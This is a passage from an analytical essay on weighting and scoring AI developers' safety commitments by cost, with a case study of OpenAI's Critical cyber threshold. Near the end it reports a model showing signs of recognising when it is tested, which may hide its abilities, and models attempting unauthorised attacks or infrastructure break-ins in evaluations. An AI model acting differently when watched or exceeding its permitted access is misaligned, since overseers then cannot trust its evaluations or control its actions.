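Credit-rating agencies calculating how often companies default on their bonds can likewise count each issuer once or weight it by how much it has borrowed. Hamilton and Cantor (2006), in *Measuring Corporate Default Rates*, explain that Moody's emphasises counting each issuer once because a given rating should mean the same likelihood of default whether the company owes $200 million or $2 billion. They consider dollar-weighted rates useful as a benchmark for a portfolio but less useful for predicting defaults. S&P Global Ratings (2025) also counts issuers equally in its annual default study.

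The distinction also applies well to AI developers. An investor who wants to know how much money was lost needs dollar weights, and one who wants to know whether the next company will default needs a count. But the case for counting assumes that, other things being equal, the size of a debt doesn't affect the risk of default. The argument about AI developers is that the risk of a breach rises with cost. A plain count therefore predicts breaches well mainly when the promises have similar costs.

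Bond analysts must also decide how to treat companies whose ratings end before the outcome is known. Moody's usually assumes that these companies would have defaulted at the same rate as similar companies that stayed in the sample, and Hamilton and Cantor find this reasonable on the available evidence. Leaving withdrawn commitments out of both sums relies on much the same assumption. It is far less plausible for commitments, because developers have a reason to withdraw the ones they would otherwise break.

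Researchers have also weighted election promises unequally, by importance rather than cost. *Which Promises Actually Matter?* (2021) measured how central each pledge in the UK Conservative Party's 2017 manifesto was to what the party offered. It used a conjoint experiment, a survey method that infers what people value from their choices between bundles of options. The resulting weights increased the importance of promises about the European Union sevenfold and more than halved that of miscellaneous administrative ones.

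The government's score fell by 21 percentage points, from 69% with equal weights to 48% with unequal weights, according to PoliticsHome, which adds that the government carried out only four of the public's top ten pledges. The University of Manchester's *Tories failed to fulfil half of their 2017 manifesto pledges, research finds* lists updating the laws on selling pets among the less important promises, and leaving the EU, reducing immigration and balancing the budget among the failures.

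The important promises were probably also the politically costly ones, so cost weights might have lowered the score as well. Unlike costs, the survey weights come from voters, so the government has little chance to influence them. A scorer of AI developers could also survey the public or outside experts on which safety promises matter most, but the result would measure importance, as existing scorecards already do.

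The closest precedent for logarithmic weights comes from online marketplaces. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*, simulated 1,000 buyers and sellers trading for six months. A fifth of them were dishonest and made many small purchases to inflate the ratings of fraudulent sellers. The system weighted each buyer's rating either by the value of the sale or by log10(1 + value).

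Weighting by plain value worked best, and the logarithm consistently made the results worse, as expected when fraud consists of many tiny sales, because the logarithm restores much of their influence. But even plain value weighting depended on the gap in purchase size. When honest purchases were about 100 times as large as dishonest ones, the best settings recommended no fraudulent sellers. When they were only ten times as large, about one in six of the sellers that the system classed as good were frauds, and honest buyers lost slightly more money to fraud than with no reputation system. This was only a simulation, and its fraudsters followed fixed rules. For AI developers, the results are more relevant to padding a record with promises that are easy to keep than to measuring cost tolerance.

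### Does a score discourage promises?

The most serious objection to any adherence score is that the safest way to get 100% is to promise nothing difficult. When somebody suggested a public "wall of shame" for companies that retreat from safety commitments, Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, warned that such a list discourages companies from making substantial promises that outsiders can check. He thinks a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any.

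Weighting by cost makes this problem worse. Suppose a developer has kept the four cheaper promises in the example and is deciding whether to add the $1 billion one, which it has an even chance of keeping. Adding the promise would lower its expected score from 100% to 90% under equal weights, but to 55% under dollar weights. A new promise can't raise a perfect score, however valuable the promise is, and the most costly promises would lower it the most if broken.

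One reply is to publish the ratio alongside the total cost each developer promised to bear and the total it bore. The table adds a third developer, C, which makes only the four lower-cost promises and keeps them all.

| Developer | Cost promised | Cost borne | Dollar-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,111.1 million | $111.1 million | 10% |
| B | $1,111.1 million | $1,000 million | 90% |
| C | $111.1 million | $111.1 million | 100% |

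This helps B, which looks worse than C on the ratio alone but has borne nine times as much cost. It helps A less. A has borne the same cost as C but still scores far lower. That seems fair if A knew it would never keep the $1 billion promise, since people may have relied on it, but harsh if A made the promise in good faith and circumstances changed.

The totals will change developers' behaviour only if readers pay attention to them. Headlines tend to quote one number, and if that number is the ratio, staying silent is still the safest strategy. Ranking developers by cost borne would create the opposite problem, because breaking a promise would not lower a developer's rank.

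A scorer could add up the cost of kept promises and subtract the cost of broken ones after multiplying the latter by a penalty. With a penalty of 1, A's total is −$889 million, B's is $889 million and C's is $111 million. A developer would then raise its expected total by making any promise it has a more than 50% chance of keeping. With a penalty of 3, it would need a chance of more than 75%. Unlike the ratio, this method rewards ambitious promises without rewarding reckless ones.

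However, all these totals give large companies an advantage, because the same promise costs them more. They also give a pointless promise that costs $1 billion as much credit as a useful one that costs the same. Dividing by revenue would help with company size, but correcting for waste requires judging each promise's value.

A more radical solution is to score every developer on the same list of commitments and give no credit for those it never made. C would then score 10%, the same as A, and would gain nothing by declining to make commitments. A reply to Stein-Perlman suggested something similar, a table showing whether each company does something, has only promised to do it, or has not promised. Stein-Perlman called this progress, but objected that nearly all existing commitments are too weak or vague, and that it is better to focus on something else. Scores based on a common list would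 also measure more than whether companies keep their word, and would be closer to the AI Safety Index with costs as weights.

### Padding the record

Developers can also respond to a score by making extra promises that are easy to keep. Suppose A adds 100 promises costing $100,000 each and keeps them all, at a total cost of $10 million.

| Weighting | A's original score | After 100 extra promises |
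|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 99% |
| Logarithm of dollars | 74% | 98% |
| Rank-sum | 67% | 98% |
| Rank-order centroid | 54% | 95% |
| Dollars | 10% | 11% |

Only dollar weights make this hard to do, since A would have to keep almost 9,000 extra promises to raise its dollar-weighted score to 50%. Logarithmic and rank-based weights also count expensive promises more, but not nearly enough to outweigh a hundred cheap ones. If the totals were published, readers could see the padding, because A would have borne only $121 million of the $1,121 million in costs it promised.

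Promises that only look expensive can still inflate a dollar-weighted score. If A promises to spend $1 billion on something it was going to buy anyway, and the scorer counts that as a cost of $1 billion, A's score rises from 10% to 53%. Keeping the promise adds nothing to A's costs, so how well dollar weights resist padding depends on how accurately the scorer estimates what a developer would have spent without the promise.

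Scorers who prefer rank-based weights can stop most padding by giving each cost tier a fixed share of the score and averaging the outcomes within it. If each of the five promises in the example represents one tier, A's hundred extra promises all fall in the cheapest tier, where it already had full marks, so its score doesn't change. A developer could still pad the top tier. If A promised and kept a trivial one-week delay in addition to the pause it broke, it would get half marks in that tier, and its rank-sum score would rise from 67% to 83%. Weighting promises by dollar cost within each tier would prevent this, and the scorer would only need to compare costs within the same tier.

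## How much the score changes when the costs are uncertain

Errors in cost change a dollar-weighted score only if they change the costs relative to one another. Overestimating every cost threefold leaves the score unchanged, just as switching from dollars to cents does. Dividing every cost by the developer's revenue in a single year has no effect either.

A developer therefore can't improve its score by exaggerating all its costs equally. It would have to exaggerate the cost of the promises it kept, or understate the cost of those it broke.

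### Which costs matter

If the weights add up to 1, a small change in the cost of commitment i changes a dollar-weighted score at the rate

dS/d(ln c_i) = w_i × (x_i − S)

Here c_i is the cost and ln is the natural logarithm, so raising c_i by 1% changes the score by about 1% of w_i × (x_i − S).

The formula follows from the definition of the score. Let K be the cost of the kept promises and C the cost of all of them, so that S = K ÷ C. Adding a dollar to c_i adds x_i dollars to K and one dollar to C, which changes S by about (x_i − S) ÷ C. Multiplying by c_i gives the effect of a proportional change in c_i, which is w_i(x_i − S) because the weight w_i is c_i ÷ C.

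A commitment's cost affects the score most when the commitment carries a large share of the weight and its outcome (100% if kept, 0% if broken) is far from the developer's overall score. If a developer scores 99%, for example, the cost of a kept commitment hardly matters. A developer that has kept every commitment scores 100% whatever the costs are.

Developer A, in the earlier example, kept four promises and broke the one that cost $1 billion. That promise has 90% of the weight and A scores 10%, so its rate is 0.9 × (0 − 0.1), or −0.09. The rate for the $100 million promise, which A kept, is almost as large in magnitude, at 0.09 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.08. The other three rates add up to less than 0.01, so a scorer doesn't need to estimate the costs of those promises carefully.

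These rates only work for small errors. For large ones, it is easier to use the ratio S ÷ (1 − S), which equals the cost of the kept promises divided by the cost of the broken ones. Developer A kept promises worth $111.1 million. If the broken promise really cost $100 million instead of $1 billion, A's score rises from 10% to 53%. If it cost $10 billion, the score falls to 1%. The table compares the five weightings.

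| Weighting | A's score if the broken promise cost $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Logarithm of dollars | 76% | 74% | 72% |
| Rank-sum | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Rank-order centroid | 64% | 54% | 54% |
| Dollars | 53% | 10% | 1% |

In the first column, the broken promise ties with another for most expensive, so the two split the top two rank-based weights equally. The rank-based scores don't change when the cost rises to $10 billion, because the order stays the same.

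Errors as large as those in the table are quite possible, since the earlier estimates of the cost of a week's delay ranged from $20 million to $1 billion. If A's broken promise was such a delay, A's dollar-weighted score could be anywhere from 10% to 85%.

### The effective number of commitments

Dollar weights are so sensitive because they put most of the score on very few commitments. The effective number of commitments measures this:

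effective number = 1 ÷ sum(w_i²)

The effective number of commitments is n when all n have equal weight and 1 when one commitment has all the weight. Economists use the same formula to express a market's concentration as an equivalent number of equal-sized competitors.

For the five commitments in the example, the effective number is 5 with equal weights, 4.8 with logarithmic weights, 4.1 with rank-sum weights, 3.2 with rank-order centroid weights and 1.2 with dollar weights. A dollar-weighted score for A therefore depends almost entirely on one promise. Adding more promises doesn't necessarily raise the effective number. If A adds a hundred promises costing $100,000 each, the effective number is still 1.2.

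The effective number can also be used to work out how far mistakes average out. If the judgements of whether a developer kept its commitments contain independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in the score is that size divided by the square root of the effective number. A scorer should publish the effective number next to any cost-weighted score, because a reader who sees 30 commitments listed will assume that the score draws on all 30.

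### A test that needs only a ranking

Sometimes a ranking of costs is enough to decide which of two developers did better. Suppose both made the same promises. The scorer goes down the list from the most costly promise to the least, keeping a running count of how many each developer has kept. If one developer's count is never behind the other's, that developer scores at least as well under every weighting that never gives a less costly promise more weight than a more costly one.

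| Commitments counted | A has kept | B has kept | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive only | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Top two | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Top three | 2 | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| Top four | 3 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| All five | 4 | 1 | 80% | 20% |

A is behind at the start and B is behind from the third commitment on, so neither passes the test.

The test works because every weighting that respects the order is a mixture of five simple ones: all the weight on the most expensive promise, the weight split equally between the top two, and so on up to an equal split among all five. Each row of the table gives the scores under one of these. If one developer does at least as well as another in every row, it also does at least as well under any mixture of the rows.

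The table also shows that, depending on the weights, A's score can range from 0% to 80% and B's from 20% to 100%. The rank-order centroid method averages the five rows, which gives 54% for A and 46% for B.

A developer that kept fewer promises can never pass the test against one that kept more, because equal weights are also consistent with the ranking, and under equal weights the developer that kept more promises scores higher. B therefore couldn't beat A on the ranking alone, however much its one kept promise cost. An argument that B did better would have to depend on how large the gaps between the costs are.

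But the test often settles the comparison when records are less lopsided. Five commitments allow 32 different records, which form 496 pairs, and the test settles 430 of those pairs, or 87%. With 30 commitments, it settles about 40% of pairs. Real records won't be spread evenly over all the possibilities, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often the test would work.

Two researchers used similar reasoning in Denver in the 1970s, when the city's police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Dawes describes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* how they separated the questions of value from the technical ones and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on stopping power and risk of injury. For all but eight of the bullets, another was at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. Under any sensible weighting,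 the best choice was one of those eight, so the argument over weights mattered less than it had seemed to.

Data envelopment analysis also avoids arguments about weights, in effect by giving each country or company the weights that produce its highest score. Saisana, Saltelli and colleagues (2006) credit it with overcoming the subjectivity of weights in country rankings, but warn that other subjective decisions remain. It is a poor fit for breach records, because any developer that had kept a single promise could score 100% by putting all the weight on that promise. Even if the weights had to follow the order of costs, A would choose equal weights and get 80%, while B would put all the weight on its one kept promise and get 100%.

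### Simulating the uncertainty

When a ranking isn't enough, a scorer can simulate the uncertainty by giving each cost a range instead of a single figure. The scorer then draws a random value from each range and calculates every developer's score, repeating these two steps thousands of times. This produces a spread of scores for each developer and a count of how often each one ranks first.

This is an established method for composite indicators, which combine several measures into one number. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, written with the European Commission's research centre, gives technical guidelines for indicators that rank countries on matters such as competitiveness or innovation. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) notes that people often doubt whether such rankings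 are robust, and proposes analysing the uncertainty while building an indicator.

*Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to composite indicators, describes two steps. Uncertainty analysis estimates how far the scores and ranks could vary, given what the scorer doesn't know. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which assumptions cause most of that variation.

Suppose each of the five costs is equally likely to be a tenth of its estimate, exactly right, or ten times its estimate. If the errors are independent, there are 243 equally likely combinations, few enough to list in full instead of drawing at random. Across them, A's dollar-weighted score ranges from 0.1% to 92%, with a median of 10%. B ranks first in 153 combinations, or 63%.

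However, cost estimates often share the same error. If the two most expensive promises both require delays, the scorer probably estimated their costs from the same guess about how much revenue depends on a new model. If that guess is wrong, both estimates will be too high or both too low, and their ratio will stay about right.

| Assumption about the errors | How often B ranks first |
|---|---|
| Up to tenfold, independent | 63% |
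| Up to tenfold, identical for the two most expensive promises | 89% |
| Up to tenfold, identical for all five | 100% |
| Up to threefold, independent | 100% |

A simulation that treats shared errors as independent therefore makes the order look more doubtful than it is. If a scorer instead assumes that independent errors are shared, B's lead will look too secure.

The last row shows that the scorer doesn't need very accurate costs to put B ahead. The $1 billion promise costs about nine times as much as the other four together, so B still leads narrowly even if that promise costs a third of its estimate and the others cost three times theirs.

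If further research confirmed the cost estimate for either the $1 billion promise or the $100 million promise, each uncertain by a factor of ten, B's share of first places would rise from 63% to only 67%. Confirming both would raise it to 100%. The order depends on the ratio of the two costs, so researching just one of them would be nearly useless. The two cheapest promises never affect the order.

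These percentages are only as accurate as the ranges. They give the chance that B has the higher dollar-weighted score, not that B is the more reliable developer. *Sensitivity analysis* counts weights and other choices of method among the uncertain inputs, and a scorer could likewise vary the choice between dollar and rank-based weights within the simulation. But that choice depends on the score's purpose, so running a separate simulation for each purpose seems better.

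### When equal weights are good enough

Psychologists found in the 1970s that weights often matter surprisingly little. Dawes compared five studies that tried to predict an outcome from several measures, such as graduate students' later performance from their test scores and grades. Equal weights predicted better than the average human judge in all five. Results for regression, which fits weights to past data, were available for four of the studies, and equal weights predicted new data better in three of them. For later staff ratings of students at one university, predictions using equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for regression and 0.19 for the admissions committee.

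One reason is that quite different weights can give similar totals. If X and Y are unrelated measures on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. A second reason is that fitted weights are unreliable without a lot of data. Dawes says regression may need as many as 15 or 20 observations for each measure before it does better than equal weights. For 30 commitments, that would require 450 to 600 AI developers, so nobody can learn the best weights from developers' records.

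Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to prove the point mathematically. He assumed k unrelated measures on a common scale, with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. He calculated that replacing every true weight with 0.5 would lower the share of variation explained in the outcome by k/96 on average. His calculation seems to contain a slip, because the average squared difference between 0.5 and a true weight is 1/48, not 1/96. With three measures, the loss would then be about 6% instead of 3%, which is still modest. Wainer concluded that prediction rarely calls for unequal weights.

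This supports the earlier case for moderately rising weights when inferring cost tolerance. But scorers still have to choose between equal weights and dollar weights, because Wainer's largest weight is only three times his smallest, while the most expensive promise in the example has 10,000 times the dollar weight of the cheapest.

If outcomes are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between a weighted score and the unweighted one is the square root of the ratio of the effective number of commitments to the actual number. For the five commitments, the correlation is 0.98 with logarithmic weights, 0.90 with rank-sum weights, 0.80 with centroid weights and 0.49 with dollar weights. Scores with logarithmic or rank-sum weights are therefore fairly good substitutes for an unweighted score, but a dollar-weighted score isn't.

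The result also depends on the measures being positively correlated, or at least not negatively correlated. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between the dollar-weighted and unweighted scores would rise from 0.49 to 0.71. If companies instead kept their easy promises to distract from the expensive ones they break, the correlation between the two scores would be lower. The White House scores are little reassurance, because the correlation across the 16 companies between the scores for red-teaming and for addressing society's greatest challenges is only about 0.14.

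Equal weights also mean something different in this research. Dawes insists on standardising the measures first, by dividing each one by its standard deviation. A promise that 98% of developers keep varies much less than one that half of them keep, so standardising would give it about 3.6 times the weight. Since nearly everyone probably keeps the promises with the lowest costs, this would be close to the reverse of cost weighting.

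Wainer and Dawes judge weights by how well they predict a separate outcome, so their results don't apply to a score that measures the share of promised sacrifice.

As a compromise, a blog post with the same title as Dawes' paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, suggests pulling weights towards equality without forcing them to be equal. One could, for example, let each weight vary around 1 by about 0.2. The blogger says they have never tried it. Such weights would give A a score of 80%, give or take about 4 points.

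### Reweighting the White House scores

This can be tried on real companies with the judgements that Wang and colleagues published on the White House commitments. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, 25 to 24. The two companies met the same 21 of the 30 indicators and missed the same two, so their order depends entirely on the other seven.

| Only OpenAI met | Only Anthropic met |
|---|---|
| Limiting access to model weights | Programme for detecting insider threats |
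| Advancing privacy | Reporting the model's limitations |
| Research on society's greatest challenges | Reporting appropriate uses |
| Education and training | |

Suppose a scorer gives more weight to a programme for detecting insider threats because it is expensive, and keeps every other indicator at a weight of 1. Anthropic and OpenAI tie at 25 points out of 31 when the programme's weight is 2, and Anthropic leads at any higher weight. At a weight of 5, Anthropic scores 82% and OpenAI 74%. The order at the top of the table therefore changes once this one indicator makes up more than 6.5% of the score, compared with 3.3% under equal weights.

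Errors in cost that several indicators share matter much less here too. If the scorer decides that all three security indicators are costly to meet and triples their weights, OpenAI stays one point ahead, because each company met two of the three.

The ranking test narrows the disagreement further if the two reporting indicators are the cheapest of the seven, which seems likely. In that case, if limiting access to model weights is the most expensive, OpenAI is never behind in the running count, so it scores at least as well as Anthropic under every weighting that respects the order. If detecting insider threats is the most expensive, neither company passes the test. A scorer could do much to settle the order just by finding out which of these two security measures costs more.

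Other indicators can't change the ranking, whatever their weight. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, so giving that indicator more weight would only bring every score closer to 100%. *Ratings and Rankings* found a related problem in other indices. In most cases, correlations between measures meant that no set of weights could give each measure its stated importance.

Weighting by cost also makes it more important how a scorer treats commitments that don't apply to a company. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir the point for detecting insider threats by default, because they didn't consider it a developer of frontier models. If that indicator had a weight above 12, Palantir would overtake OpenAI because of a promise that arguably didn't apply to it. Anthropic likewise got four points by default for watermarking, since its models don't produce audio or images, while OpenAI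 earned the same four with working tools. Leaving those four indicators out of Anthropic's record lowers its score from 80% to 77%, and the insider-threat indicator would then need a weight of about 2.9 to put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. A scorer who weights by cost should leave out commitments that don't apply.

A single disputed judgement could matter as much as the indicator weights. Anthropic's policy mentioned tools for managing access, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point for limiting access because the policy didn't specifically mention model weights. If they had awarded it, the two companies would have tied at 25 points. Doubling the weight of the insider-threat indicator has the same effect on their order.

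### Wrong costs and wrong outcomes

Errors in outcomes generally change the score more than errors in cost. Changing an outcome from broken to kept raises the score by the commitment's whole weight, while a small error in its cost changes the score by only a fraction of that. The table shows the effects on A's dollar-weighted score, in percentage points.

| Promise | Outcome | If it cost 10% more | If the outcome was wrong |
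|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Kept | +0.001 | −0.01 |
| $1 million | Kept | +0.01 | −0.1 |
| $10 million | Kept | +0.1 | −1 |
| $100 million | Kept | +0.8 | −9 |
| $1 billion | Broken | −0.8 | +90 |

A tenfold overestimate of the $1 billion cost changes A's score by 43 points, about half as much as wrongly recording that promise as broken. Correcting the cost could raise A's score to 100% only if the promise turned out to cost nothing.

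Errors in judging outcomes also average out less with dollar weights. Suppose one judgement in seven is wrong, the rate estimated earlier for a single scorer before any discussion. The typical error in a score based on the five commitments is then about 16 points with equal weights and 32 points with dollar weights. For a score based on 30 equally weighted indicators, it is about 6 points.

Scorers should therefore put most of their effort into establishing whether a developer kept its most expensive promises. They should then check the relative costs of the few commitments with the largest absolute values of w_i × (x_i − S). For A, that means comparing the cost of the $1 billion promise with that of the $100 million one. The cost estimates for the other three could be wrong by a factor of two without changing A's score by even one percentage point.

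## Commitments that have never been tested

Many of the promises that would require the largest sacrifices from a developer haven't come due, so scorers can't yet tell whether it will keep them. A promise to pause usually depends on a trigger, such as a model reaching a danger threshold, which may take years to happen, whereas promises to publish documents tend to have deadlines. A developer's early record will therefore consist mostly of promises that were easy to keep, with no outcomes yet for the ones that would reveal most about how much it is willing to sacrifice.

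### Why an outcome can be missing

Some commitments are untested because the condition that triggers them hasn't occurred. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises that if a model can fully automate AI research, the company will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as rating the model one level below that threshold. If the rating is right, OpenAI has not had to act on the promise for this model.

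Other commitments aren't due yet. OpenAI's computing pledge runs until July 2027, so there is still time to keep it if the company was free to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year.

A commitment's trigger may also have occurred without outsiders being able to tell. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve OpenAI's highest rating for biological threats, but he isn't confident that they don't. According to the system card he quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so its results may understate what it can do. A scorer should list doubtful triggers separately from untested commitments, because an outside reviewer could resolve the doubt now, while an untested commitment can't be tested until its trigger occurs.

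Some promises can never be tested because nobody has defined what would trigger them. The Future of Life Institute makes this criticism of recent calls by AI developers for an option to pause, which also don't specify what would end a pause or who would decide. A scorer should leave such statements out of the record because they are too vague to count as commitments.

Finally, a commitment may not apply to a developer. Wang and colleagues gave default points for watermarking to companies that make no audio or image models. With those points, the average for watermarking was 92.2%, but the eight companies to which it applied averaged 83.9%. (If the other eight all got 100%, the overall average implies 84.4%, so one of the published figures is slightly off.) Watermarking was the best-kept commitment either way, but the default points inflate individual companies' scores, especially low ones.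 A company with 11 points out of 30, four of them by default, scores 37%, but would score 27% without those four indicators.

A scorer using dollar weights can solve this problem by estimating costs separately for each company. A watermarking commitment costs nothing for a company with no images to mark, so the commitment gets no weight. But if the scorer assigns every company the same typical cost, as the five-tier ranking does, the commitment keeps its full weight and the scorer has to remove it by hand.

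### Five rules for an untested promise

Suppose that in the five-commitment example, developer D has kept its four cheaper promises, which cost from $100,000 to $100 million, but nothing has yet triggered its $1 billion promise. A scorer could treat that promise in at least five ways.

| Rule | Equal weights | Dollar weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 100% | 100% |
| Count it as kept | 100% | 100% |
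| Count it as half kept | 90% | 55% |
| Report the worst and best cases | 80–100% | 10–100% |
| Predict it, assuming an 83% chance that D keeps it | 97% | 85% |

D's score is the same whether its untested promise is left out or counted as kept, but only because D has kept every promise that was tested. If D had broken its $100 million promise, its dollar-weighted score would be 10% with the untested promise left out and 91% with it counted as kept.

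Counting untested promises as kept is the worst of these rules because developers can raise their scores by making promises that will never come due. Developer A, which broke its $1 billion promise, has a dollar-weighted score of 10%. If it promised to spend $10 billion after an event that will almost certainly never happen, its score would rise to 91%.

Leaving untested promises out prevents that, but D's 100% score then depends on promises that make up only a tenth of the cost it agreed to bear. Leaving them out also amounts to predicting that D will do as well on the untested promise as on the others. Counting the promise as half kept is a prediction too, and it gives a developer with a long record the same credit as one with none.

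Reporting the worst and best cases requires no prediction. Let K be the share of the weight on promises the developer has kept, and U the share on untested ones. The developer's score will be K if it breaks all the untested promises and K + U if it keeps them all, so the range is U wide. For D, U is 20 percentage points with equal weights, 33 with rank-sum weights, 46 with rank-order centroid weights and 90 with dollar weights.

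The scorer knows equally little about D with either method. The dollar-weighted range is wide, at 10–100%, because the untested commitment accounts for most of what D promised to give up. A plain count of commitments gives a narrower range of 80–100% only because it treats a $1 billion promise as no more important than a $100,000 one.

Ranges can still settle some comparisons. D kept the same four promises as A, so even if it breaks the fifth, it can't score lower than A under any weighting. But D could end up above or below B, which kept only the $1 billion promise and has a dollar-weighted score of 90%.

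A scorer could narrow the range by multiplying the cost of an untested promise by the chance that its trigger will ever occur. If that chance is 10%, the $1 billion promise has an expected cost of $100 million, and D's dollar-weighted range becomes 53–100%. This makes sense for measuring how much a developer agreed to sacrifice when it made its promises, but not for predicting what it will do once the trigger occurs, because by then the cost is the full $1 billion.

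### What do cheap promises predict?

The best-known rule for predicting the next outcome from a short record is due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If a developer has kept s promises out of n, the chance that it will keep the next one is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After four promises kept out of four, Laplace's rule gives 5/6, or 83%. The figure is below 100% because a less reliable developer could have produced the same record. For example, a developer that keeps 80% of its promises has a 41% chance of keeping four in a row. The rule starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then weights each rate p by p⁴ (the chance that it would produce four kept promises) and takes the average.

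The rule assumes that the next promise is like the earlier ones. It gives an 83% chance that the developer will keep that promise whether it costs $100,000 or $1 billion, although the argument for cost weighting is that those chances differ. The earlier two-developer model allows for cost. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be the reliable one or the opportunist, then sees it keep four $100,000 promises. The table ignores lapses.

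| Next promise | Chance of keeping it before seeing the record | After four kept $100,000 promises | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 94% | 95% | 83% |
| $100 million | 45% | 56% | 83% |
| $1 billion | 25% | 31% | 83% |

Laplace's rule underestimates the chance that the developer will keep the cheap promise and greatly overestimates the chance that it will keep the expensive ones. The four kept promises raise the chance that it will keep a $100 million promise by only 11 percentage points, because the opportunist would keep all four about 60% of the time. Keeping one $100 million promise is as much evidence of reliability as keeping about 31 promises that cost $100,000 each.

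The observer's initial belief matters more than the record. Consider two observers who have seen the developer keep the same four promises. The one who initially gave it a 10% chance of being reliable would now give it a 15% chance of keeping a $100 million promise, while the one who started at 90% would give it an 83% chance.

D's record is much better evidence, since D kept promises costing up to $100 million. In this model, D is almost certainly the reliable developer, but its chance of keeping the $1 billion promise is still only 50%, because the reliable developer's cost tolerance is exactly $1 billion. Using 50% instead of Laplace's 83% lowers D's dollar-weighted score from 85% to 55%. But the 50% is hardly more trustworthy than the 83%, since it follows from an assumption that no developer has a tolerance above $1 billion.

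With dollar weights, each 10-point error in the prediction changes D's score by 9 points, compared with 2 points under equal weights. If scorers publish a predicted score at all, they should publish the range alongside it and state their method.

### How much does a clean record prove?

The statistical rule of three puts the true failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure. A developer that has kept all 30 of its promises could therefore still have a breach rate of up to about 10% for promises of that kind, and one that has kept all 100 could have a rate of up to about 3%.

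The 3 comes from finding the failure rate p that would produce a clean record over n promises only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. The approximation is poor for very short records. For four promises, it gives 75%, but the exact limit is 53%. For one promise, the exact limit is 95%, which is almost uninformative.

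The rule requires each promise to have the same chance of failure. A hundred documents published on time may show that a developer publishes at least 97% of its documents on time, but they give no upper bound on how often it would abandon a pause. The outcomes must also be independent. If one diligent employee wrote all hundred documents, the record mostly shows what happens while that person works there.

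A scorer should therefore apply the rule separately to each cost tier. For pauses, n will usually be zero or one, and a developer that has never faced a trigger could have any breach rate from 0 to 100%.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

In 2026, the condition for one of these promises was met. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised to have adequate safeguards for any such model during development as well as before release, and to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

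OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could no longer rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI published the system card two days later.

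OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not halt it. Whether that kept the promise depends partly on when the trigger came. If it came on 1 September, OpenAI had already described its safeguards for a model at this level and no longer had to halt. But Astra clearly acquired its abilities before the day OpenAI confirmed them. If the trigger came by 7 August, OpenAI had to halt development completely unless it had already specified a Critical standard.

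The controls that OpenAI announced that day might have amounted to such a standard, but outsiders can't check because the framework didn't describe one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. The fairest code for this promise is probably "unknown". A scorer who interprets unclear wording against its author would code it as "partly kept", since OpenAI stopped some of the work.

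The wording also affects the cost of keeping a promise, so a commitment can be triggered without testing whether the developer will bear a large cost. A halt might last a few days if it ends once the company has written down a standard, but it could last for months if it ends once outsiders have confirmed the safeguards work. A scorer who had treated this promise as an open-ended pause would have overestimated what OpenAI had agreed to give up.

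The promise about release is no easier to judge. OpenAI had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it published evidence that it had. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In tests modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure, while Sol tried 56% of the time.

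These are OpenAI's own tests, and not all the outside evidence agrees. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The framework doesn't set a numerical threshold for sufficient safety. According to OpenAI's summary, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override that group.

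The promise about release is now tested often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, two more models with that rating, followed later in the month. That makes four comparable tests in about eleven weeks. Even if outsiders could confirm that OpenAI kept the promise all four times, the true breach rate could still be as high as 53%.

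Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. Improving the rules may be a sensible response to new evidence, but scorers should judge Astra by the version in force when the trigger occurred.

### Two pauses in training

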